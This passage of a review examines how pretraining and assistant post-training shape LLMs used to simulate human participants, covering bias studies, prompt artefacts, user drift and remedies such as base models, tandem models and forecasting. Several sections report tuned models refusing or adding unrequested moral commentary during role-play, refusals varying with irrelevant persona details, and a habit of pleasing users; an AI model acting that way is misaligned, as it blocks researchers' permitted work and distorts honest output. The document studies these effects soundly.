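### Swapping the tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigated where models get their cognitive biases by training two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. The study repeated this three times with different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

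Each of the 32 bias tests compared the models' answers to two versions of a question. In a test of anchoring, for example, one version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the answer moves towards the added number, as people's answers do.

If biases come mainly from the instruction data, models trained on the same instruction data should have similar scores whichever pretrained model they started from. The team treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the average distances between points.

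| Models grouped by | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |

Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had trained. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. But models with different pretraining were only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, so the groups overlap a great deal. Chance also had a sizeable influence. When the team retrained OLMo and T5 on their original kinds of data, the average bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

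The experiment compares two kinds of tuning rather than tuning with no tuning. The original versions of the models show why this difference matters. In the next table, belief bias means judging an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable, and the certainty effect means overvaluing a sure outcome.

| | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
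| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Both base models had scores close to zero, and tuning changed most of these scores a lot. For valid arguments, it moved the two models' scores in opposite directions, and after the instruction data were swapped, most of the OLMo models still scored below zero and most of the T5 models above. The effect of tuning therefore depended on which model received it, which is again an interaction. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by assuming that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that tuning brings out. Alternatively, the base models may have scored near zero because they didn't follow the questions well enough to show any bias.

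Their "pretraining" also covers differences in size and design between T5 and OLMo, as well as in data, so the result does not cleanly measure the effect of the source population. The main experiment used instruction tuning without preference training, so it provides little evidence about the influence of raters.

### A bias toward inaction

In moral dilemmas, the suspected cause of the difference between models and people is instead tuning. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked a range of models to decide as people would in realistic dilemmas, or to advise people facing them. People tend to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did and usually endorsed inaction. They were also more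 altruistic than the human participants in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good.

A second study found that most of the models, unlike people and GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas.

The preference for "no" makes omission bias hard to measure with a single wording. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time when asked whether to act, and 60% of the time when asked whether to hold back. It chooses inaction in 80% of cases with the first wording but only 40% with the second. Averaged over both wordings, it chooses inaction 60% of the time and says "no" 70% of the time. Measured from an even split, its omission bias is therefore 10 points and its bias towards "no" is 20 points. A researcher who used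 only the first wording would see a 30-point omission bias, three times its real size.

Chatbot tuning may plausibly have caused both biases. An assistant that has learned to decline doubtful requests may keep declining when it plays a role, and "don't" is usually the safer advice. But the model could also have learned an omission bias from its pretraining text, since people have one too.

Tuning could affect some biases without contradicting the results on swapped instruction data. A model could learn a mild omission bias from human writing, and tuning could then strengthen it while leaving the model's anchoring bias much the same. Researchers therefore need to trace each bias separately, and a finding about one is weak evidence about simulated behaviour in general.

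### The limits of base-tuned pairs

Comparing a base model with its tuned version is the most direct way to measure an alignment effect, but the two often also differ in how well they can do the task. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared the tuned and untuned versions of six open models as survey respondents and found that neither kind was consistently better. Untuned models may reflect a fuller range of views but take on roles less readily, while tuned models follow instructions better but sometimes refuse or add moral commentary.

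Poor role-playing makes the size of an alignment effect uncertain. In the invented example at the start of this section, lone base agents cooperated 60% of the time and tuned agents 75%. Suppose the 60% covered only usable replies, and 30% of the base model's replies were unusable. Its true cooperation rate could then be anywhere from 42% (0.7 × 60%), if every unusable reply stood for defection, to 72%, if every one stood for cooperation. The effect of tuning could therefore be anything from 3 to 33 percentage points, even with unlimited trials.

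Discarding unusable replies from both models doesn't solve this, because they fail for different reasons. A base model may wander off the subject at any point, whereas a tuned model is more likely to refuse when the subject is sensitive. Refusals can also depend on irrelevant parts of the persona. Lyman and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4's refusals varied with the sports team a person supported. The discarded replies may then come disproportionately from certain kinds of simulated people, which adds a sampling effect to the comparison.

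The choice of prompt format causes a similar problem. If each model gets the format it was trained on, the researcher changes both the model and the format at once. The best available solution is to test both models in both formats, as the study of bargaining games did.

An open model from another developer is a poor substitute for the unreleased base version of a commercial model, because it differs in training text, size and raters. Leaving out the persona doesn't turn a tuned model into a base model either, so the twin study's prompt with no personal information elicits GPT-4.1's default answers after all its post-training.

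Even a newly released base model may show some assistant-like behaviour. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, people have posted many chatbot conversations and much other chatbot-written text online, and some of this has probably entered the training data for later models. Developers may also add question-and-answer material before post-training. A base model trained on such text could already be a little too polite, in which case comparing it with its tuned version would understate how much assistant training and assistant-like text have together affected the simulated people. Researchers could check this by comparing base models trained on text collected before and after 2022, but would need to keep everything else about the models the same.

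Even without these problems, comparing a base model with its post-trained version measures only the overall effect of post-training. Instruction tuning, preference training, safety training and reasoning training may have opposite effects that partly cancel out. Outsiders can tell which stage caused a change only if the developer releases a copy of the model after each stage, as OLMo-2's developers do for several stages.

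### Artefacts of the experiment

Some behaviour that looks like a product of training comes from what the researchers wrote in the prompt. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, audited 42 studies of simulated groups published between 2023 and 2025. They asked whether each study met six conditions, whose initials form the name:

- Profile: the agents have different backgrounds or personalities.
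- Interaction: the agents respond to one another, not to figures that the researcher supplies.
- Memory: the agents keep and update information over time.
- Minimal control: the prompt doesn't tell agents to show the behaviour under study.
- Unawareness: the agents can't tell what the experiment is about.
- Realism: the researchers compare the results with data on people, not only with a theory.

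The auditors couldn't access the simulation for eight of the studies. Of the other 34, only three met all six conditions. Five language models were shown the studies' prompts and correctly identified the purpose of the experiment in 47.6% of cases. The same models classified 65.3% of the prompts as too controlling, but that is probably too high, because they often flagged personality descriptions that human experts considered legitimate.

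Zhou and colleagues then repeated five experiments with the faults removed. The original prompt for a fake news simulation told agents to show confirmation bias, and 56% of them came to believe the news. Without that instruction, 33% did. In a telephone game, where agents pass a message along a chain, the original prompt asked for as much accuracy as possible. The message changed faster without this request. In an experiment on following the crowd, agents changed their answers less often when they had to learn the others' views from a discussion than when they were given the original count of how many others had chosen each answer.

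Another experiment tested balance theory, which holds that friendships settle into stable patterns, such as two friends who share an enemy. In the original design, agents saw who was friends with whom, and 60.7% of groups of three ended up balanced. Some agents mentioned the theory by name in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%. However, the original figure may not be evidence of balance, because 62.5% of groups would be balanced if each of the three pairs were friends or enemies at random and feelings were always mutual. Five of the eight possible patterns count as balanced.

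The new versions usually changed several things at once. Agents in a discussion may follow the crowd less because they no longer suspect a test of conformity, or because the majority is harder to see in a conversation than in a count. The team separated the changes only for the balance experiment, where hiding the purpose reduced balance by 26%, giving agents different profiles reduced it by 14%, and interaction alone made almost no difference. None of the reruns included people, so a weaker effect is not necessarily less human. In the fifth rerun, a simulation of how social networks grow, removing the faults brought the result closer to Twitter data.

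Researchers could easily mistake these faults for alignment effects. Tuned models follow instructions better than base models, so a prompt that demands confirmation bias should produce more of it in the tuned model. A researcher who compared the two would conclude that post-training makes agents biased, when it had only made them follow the prompt more closely. Tuned models may also be better at using what they have learned about famous experiments.

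However, meeting all six conditions doesn't remove the effects of training. "Generative Agents" was one of the three studies that passed the audit, yet the residents of Smallville, its simulated town, were overly polite.

### Treatments that change the person

User drift, in which a treatment changes who the simulated person is, can also be mistaken for an effect of training. George Gui and Olivier Toubia, two members of the digital-twin team, raised this problem in an earlier paper on causal inference. Peng and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that models struggle to treat a change in the prompt as unrelated to everything else.

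In the example of the two health coaches, drift created a difference where none existed. It can also hide a real effect, such as that of a price rise. Suppose 40% of a café's customers are well-off. Of these, 80% would buy a coffee at $3 and 70% at $6. Of the other customers, 60% would buy at $3 and 20% at $6. Raising the price from $3 to $6 therefore cuts sales from 68% of customers to 40%. But a model given the $6 price may simulate the customers of an expensive café, most of them well-off. If 80% of the simulated customers at $6 are well-off, 60% of all simulated customers buy, and the price rise seems to reduce sales by only 8 percentage points instead of 28.

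The twin study offers some indirect support for this concern. Its twins, whose prompts already contained hundreds of facts about each person, predicted differences between people less well when the questions varied from one participant to the next. Other features of those questions could also explain the result.

The same problem can affect a comparison of base and tuned models. If the tuned model is better at inferring that customers of an expensive café are rich, its simulated customers will seem less sensitive to price than the base model's. A researcher might attribute this to a trained habit of agreeing to buy, when the two models are only simulating different customers. The problem can also affect a comparison of agents alone and in a group. The group prompt has to mention other players, and a model may infer from this that the game is a team exercise for cooperative people. To measure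 how much of the group's effect comes from that inference, researchers could give a lone agent the group prompt with scripted replies from the others, and test it for drift with questions about its age or occupation.

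## Attempts to restore human-like behaviour

If assistant training distorts simulated people, training models on human choices or going back to base models should reduce the distortion. If a better prompt is enough, the tuned model can still produce the human behaviour when the task is described correctly. Each remedy is therefore also an imperfect test of what caused the distortion, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

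### Training on human choices

Researchers made Centaur by further training Llama-3.1-70B on records from roughly 60,000 participants in Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. It learned to predict what people chose in psychology experiments, including their mistakes. When Binz and colleagues tested it on experiments outside its training data, its predictions had improved by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true gain is plausibly between about 0.08 and 0.48. Instruction tuning made predictions worse by an average of 0.11 on the same scale, though that average covers other models and experiments.

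Training after the base stage can therefore make a model more human-like if it has the right objective. But Centaur started from the base version of Llama, so it had no assistant training to undo. Its gain shows that some of the gap between models and people exists before post-training.

On SimBench, ordinary instruction tuning did better than Centaur. The table also includes Minitaur, a smaller model of the same kind.

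| Llama-3.1 version | Base | Trained on human choices | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.21 | 8.54 (Centaur) | 16.56 |
| 8 billion parameters | 4.12 | 14.50 (Minitaur) | −0.15 |

On both benchmarks, training on human choices improves on the base model. Their results for ordinary tuning differ, partly because the material differs. Centaur learned from transcripts of laboratory sessions, the same kind of material as Psych-201, while SimBench consists of single questions, many of them from opinion surveys. The scoring differs too. Hu and colleagues list Centaur among the base models, whose answers they took from token probabilities, whereas the instruction-tuned Llama wrote out percentages, a method that suits tuned models better.

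Hu and colleagues attribute the result to how much people disagree. In their account, instruction tuning helps on questions where most people agree, while Centaur keeps the base model's ability to predict divided opinion. They suggest that the best simulators will need to combine these strengths.

The smaller models complicate this account, because Minitaur beat both its instruction-tuned counterpart and the much larger Centaur. Lower numerical precision may explain some of Centaur's deficit. Hu and colleagues ran the largest base models at 4-bit precision and the smaller ones at 8-bit to save memory. In a check on the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, reducing precision from 16 bits to 4 raised the error by 0.010, equivalent to about 3 points of SimBench score.

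The main drawback of this remedy is that it needs human data. According to *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, such data are scarcest for complicated strategic decisions, where simulations would be most useful, and training on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Centaur's gain on new laboratory experiments is thus weak evidence that it would simulate customers well.

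### Keeping the spread of answers

Another idea is to keep instruction tuning but stop it from narrowing a model's answers. Hu and colleagues call this distribution-preserving alignment and propose it as a goal for future work. They suggest it might be done by blending the weights of different models after training, or by strengthening the influence of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) over the default assistant persona, but they test neither method.

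The spread of answers could survive because of the choice of training objective. Suppose a model learns from the answers of the town that was divided 60/30/10 over a car park. Its average loss is lowest, at 0.90, when it gives the three answers exactly those probabilities, so training on people's answers penalises overconfidence, which training on rewards alone does not.

Centaur also learns from people's answers in their real proportions, and purpose-trained user models do much the same with conversations. Xiao and colleagues' preference matching would not do this, because it reproduces the raters' preferences instead.

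Preventing the loss of entropy might bring a small average benefit. In Hu and colleagues' mediation analysis, this loss lowered tuned models' average SimBench score by only 1.74 points, so a method that prevented it and changed nothing else would raise the score by about that much. The benefit should be larger on divisive questions, which are often the ones researchers want to simulate.

### Base models with a life story

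Researchers can also skip post-training altogether. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of the people who wrote its training text. In their notation, the probability that someone says u after the conversation c is

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c) dz

where z is the speaker's state, including their beliefs, mood and goals. The model in effect picks a plausible speaker and then writes what that speaker would say. A short conversation fits many speakers, so the replies vary. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training replaces this mixture with one assistant personality that hardly depends on the context.

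A few demographic facts leave most of z open. A prompt for a 45-year-old nurse might produce a smoker in one run and a marathon runner in the next. Kang and colleagues do not count this as an error, because both fit the description. The same gap causes user drift. One solution is to add each new trait to the prompt as it appears. Another is to start with a long life story, which the base model continues as a text instead of following as an instruction.

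Life stories alone don't seem to be enough. Taubenfeld and colleagues also gave their simulated partisans life stories, but ran them on a tuned model, and the partisans still drifted. The comparison is loose because a model wrote those stories. Binz and colleagues' short interviews hardly improved base models' predictions, though the interviews contained far less information than a life story.

Kang and colleagues used samples of a person's conversation instead of a life story. They had seven pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families write a person's next message in five sets of real conversations, including Reddit threads, chats with AI assistants and trip-planning dialogues. They gave the base models the conversation as plain text, and also told the tuned models to continue as the user.

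The team measured similarity to human messages with MAUVE, which is close to 1 when two collections contain the same kinds of text in the same proportions. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and on two sets of chatbot conversations, and tuned models scored substantially lower. The tuned models also assigned far higher probability to their own messages than to people's, while base models assigned about the same probability to both.

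In one example from a trip-planning task, the simulated user had ten private preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker opened by asking how they were, the real person and the base model each said they were fine and thanked the speaker. The tuned model said it was in town for the day and asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. These counts probably exaggerate the gap, because tuned models tended to repeat the wording of their instructions, which made their preferences easier for the automatic annotator to spot.

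Since the pairs match, these results are fairly direct evidence that tuning changes how a simulated user talks, although the two kinds of model also received different prompts. They are weaker evidence about what a simulated user would do, such as accept a refund or cancel an order. The base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested already represented older people poorly, and Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models understated the differences between groups. Kang and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they attribute bias, sycophancy and lack of diversity in simulations to post-training and claim that base models don't share these faults.

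Using a base model also has drawbacks. It may go off topic, lose track of what the person wants in a long conversation, or write something harmful. It also has too much knowledge, although Kang and colleagues say that base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, usually less often than people make them.

### Tandem models

To reduce these problems, Kang and colleagues combined the two kinds of model in a tandem. The base model writes several possible messages, and a tuned model chooses one. The tuned model can reject messages but not rewrite them, so none of its phrasing enters the conversation.

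The next table shows how much each simulated user's pattern of conversational moves, such as asking for something or giving information, differed from people's in conversations about practical tasks. Scores run from 0 (identical) to 1, so lower is better.

| Simulated user | Single moves | Sequences of three |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.088 | 0.280 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 0.181 | 0.330 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, tuned | 0.195 | 0.346 |
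| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, tuned | 0.119 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.180 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned for reasoning | 0.184 | 0.389 |

The tandem was the closest to people on both measures. Its MAUVE scores and variety were nearly the same as those of the base models. The differences between base and tuned models were mostly small here, and tuning made Qwen2.5-14B more human-like.

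If a tuned model can pick out a suitable human message that it would not have written, much of the distortion must be in how it writes. This fits the finding that tuned models are often better at estimating people's answers than at answering as those people would.

However, the distortion can return when the tuned model chooses among the base model's messages. In the earlier example, the base model's betrayed business partner forgives 30% of the time. If the base model offers eight replies and the tuned model always picks a forgiving one when it can, the partner forgives in 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94% of cases, slightly more than the 91% from the most heavily tuned model in that example. The MAUVE scores suggest that no distortion this large occurred in these conversations, but few of them are likely to have involved betrayal. A tandem for a quarrel or a negotiation would need a supervisor that judges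 whether a reply suits the character, regardless of whether it is kind.

A tandem also has to generate several messages for each one it uses, and it needs a base model, which the developers of the strongest commercial models don't release. Kang and colleagues are also exploring having the supervisor estimate how likely the person would be to know a fact, then accept the message with that probability. If 30% of ten-year-olds know the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit, about 30% of simulated ones would be allowed to know it.

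### Explaining the experiment to the model

*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* tests a two-stage prompting method that researchers can use without changing the model. The first stage, context formation, describes the experiment's design, including the conditions that the simulated participant is not in. The second, context navigation, tells the participant how to reason about the decision. The study used this method to repeat three experiments with GPT-4o, starting each time from the original instructions and a request to reason step by step.

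| Experiment | Original instructions | Design explained | Design and reasoning explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of groceries | Not reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| Buying from a queue | Not reproduced | One of two findings | Both findings |
| Crowdfunding | Reversed | Reversed | Reproduced |

In the price experiment, people decided whether to buy everyday products priced from zero to twice the normal level, and bought less as prices rose. GPT-4o's simulated shoppers bought less when a product was free than when it was moderately priced, because they took the zero price for a mistake or a trick. Once the prompt explained that the experimenters had varied the prices, the share who bought fell steadily as prices rose, from nearly 100% to about 40%. Adding advice on how to reason brought no further improvement.

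The queue experiment required participants to draw conclusions from other people's behaviour. Four people took turns deciding whether to buy a product that was equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. Each began with $4 and lost $1 for every period of waiting, and every earlier buyer made the wait one period longer. In the first condition, nobody knew the product's value. In the second, each person had a 50% chance of knowing it, so a long queue was a good sign and an empty one a bad sign. People who didn't know the value bought less often when the queue was empty in the second condition than in the first, and long waits put them off less.

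With the original instructions, GPT-4o ignored the signal. It compared the $4 it would keep by not buying with

4 − w + 1.75

where w is the wait and 1.75 is the product's average value. Buying is better only if w is below 1.75, so the simulated buyers bought from an empty queue and never from a longer one, in both conditions. Explaining the design reproduced the first finding for the wrong reason. The buyers became more cautious on learning that others might know more, but still drew no conclusion from the queue. Both findings appeared only when the prompt told them to start with a belief about the product, consider what the visible cue suggested and update the belief. Even then the sizes were off. The first effect was about a third as large as in the original experiment, and the second nearly twice as large.

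In the crowdfunding experiment, inventors who knew whether their invention was good could promise investors a bonus if the project failed to raise enough money. Good inventions were funded more often when inventors chose whether to offer the bonus than when it was assigned at random. GPT-4o produced the opposite result until the prompt included instructions for participants to state prior probabilities, apply Bayes' rule and compare expected payoffs. Few investors do these calculations in their heads, so the simulated participants probably reached the human result by a different method from most people. A matching result therefore doesn't show that the simulation works as people do.

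GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also reproduced all three experiments with both stages. In the queue experiment, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only the explanation of the design, which suggests that better reasoning can replace some of the advice.

The price experiment is the most informative about causes. The model could already produce a normal demand curve but had misread the situation, so post-training had not erased the ability. Because the study tested no base models, it can't show whether post-training made the misreading more likely.

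The other two successes provide less independent evidence, because researchers simulating a published experiment can take the advice on reasoning from the original paper's explanation of its result. If a simulation follows this advice and reproduces the result, it only weakly supports the explanation. The method also deliberately violates two of the conditions in Zhou and colleagues' audit, unawareness and minimal control.

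The study argues that GPT-4o wasn't simply remembering the published queue experiment, because then it would also have succeeded with the original instructions. But a prompt that spells out both conditions may also make a published experiment easier to recognise. For new experiments, the study recommends basing the advice on pilot research, for example by asking people to think aloud, and revising it as results come in. Researchers could easily keep revising until the result looks right, so they would need to finalise the prompt before the final run.

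### Forecasts and performances

Some prompts avoid role-play by asking the model to forecast what people will do. SimBench, for example, asks tuned models for percentages. Large tuned models are usually better at this than at answering as individuals. Telling them to first consider the group's different perspectives made little difference. GPT-4.1's SimBench score fell from 34.55 to 33.11, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 32.89 to 33.16.

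A program can then draw simulated answers at random from the estimated percentages, which restores variety without retraining. But drawing each answer separately loses the connections between one person's answers. If half the town owns a dog and half the town walks in the park every morning, separate draws put about a quarter of the town in both groups, even if nearly all the walkers are dog owners. To keep these connections, the model would have to estimate how often answers occur together, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as questions are added.

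*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's forecasts of 30 classic social experiments with its behaviour when simulating them. Each experiment changes one thing, such as whether group members can punish one another. In one test, the model read a description and judged which way the change would move the result. In the other, the same model played all the participants, and the team measured which way the result moved. The score is the share of correct directions minus the share of reversed ones, so it runs from −1 to 1.

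GLM-5.3, the best of the eight tuned models, scored 0.847 when judging and 0.453 when simulating. In an average set of 30 simulations, about 20 effects were in the right direction, 6 were in the wrong direction and 4 didn't appear. All eight models scored 0.37 to 0.51 higher when judging than when simulating.

The simulations were poor, but the gap between the judging and simulation scores overstates how much better the models understand people than imitate them. In 27 of the 30 experiments, the expected effect is an increase. If the judging questions presented every comparison the same way round, a model that always answered "increase" would score (27 − 3) / 30 = 0.80, and only GLM-5.3 scored higher. The experiments are also well known, so their results may have been in the models' training data.

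In the original study, readers were more likely to upvote a comment that started with an extra upvote. GLM-5.3 predicted this result correctly but failed to reproduce it in simulation, because all 12 simulated readers upvoted the comment whatever its starting score. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model's habit of pleasing users caused this. That explanation fits what raters reward, but Zheng and colleagues included no base models to test it.

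The team also tried to improve GLM-5.3's simulations.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original simulation | 0.453 |
| With the model's own forecast in the prompt | 0.520 |
| Worst of five rewordings of the role instructions | 0.220 |
| Best of five rewordings | 0.593 |
| Agents following fixed rules that GLM-5.3 wrote | 0.853 |

Giving the model its own forecast made no statistically significant difference, although the test could have missed a fairly large gain. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect. However, a researcher who tries five wordings and keeps the best is fitting the prompt to experiments with known answers, so the improvement may not carry over to a new experiment.

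The rule-based agents did as well as the forecasts. GLM-5.3 wrote their rules once, with full information about how the simulated environment worked, and each agent then acted only on the information available to it. Their success shows that the simulations could produce the right results, so the design of the simulations doesn't explain the failures. It is weaker evidence that the rules describe people, because a model that predicts a certain result can write rules that produce it.

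A forecast from a large tuned model is usually better than a simulation for a question such as whether a price rise will reduce sales. It takes less compute, and errors can't build up from one round to the next. In *Bias Cascade*, simulations did worse the more steps lay between the change and the result. Averaged over the eight models, judging scored 0.52 and simulating 0.51 for experiments in social psychology, but 0.60 and 0.01 for experiments on networks and communication.

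A company that wants to test how its customer-service agent handles an angry caller needs a model to play the caller, so a forecast is of little use. A forecast may also miss behaviour that nobody has described before, such as the naming-game groups always settling on M. In these cases researchers need the model to act out the people, and they can check the result against the model's own forecast. If the two disagree, as they did over the upvoted comment, the transcripts may show where the simulated people stopped behaving like real ones.
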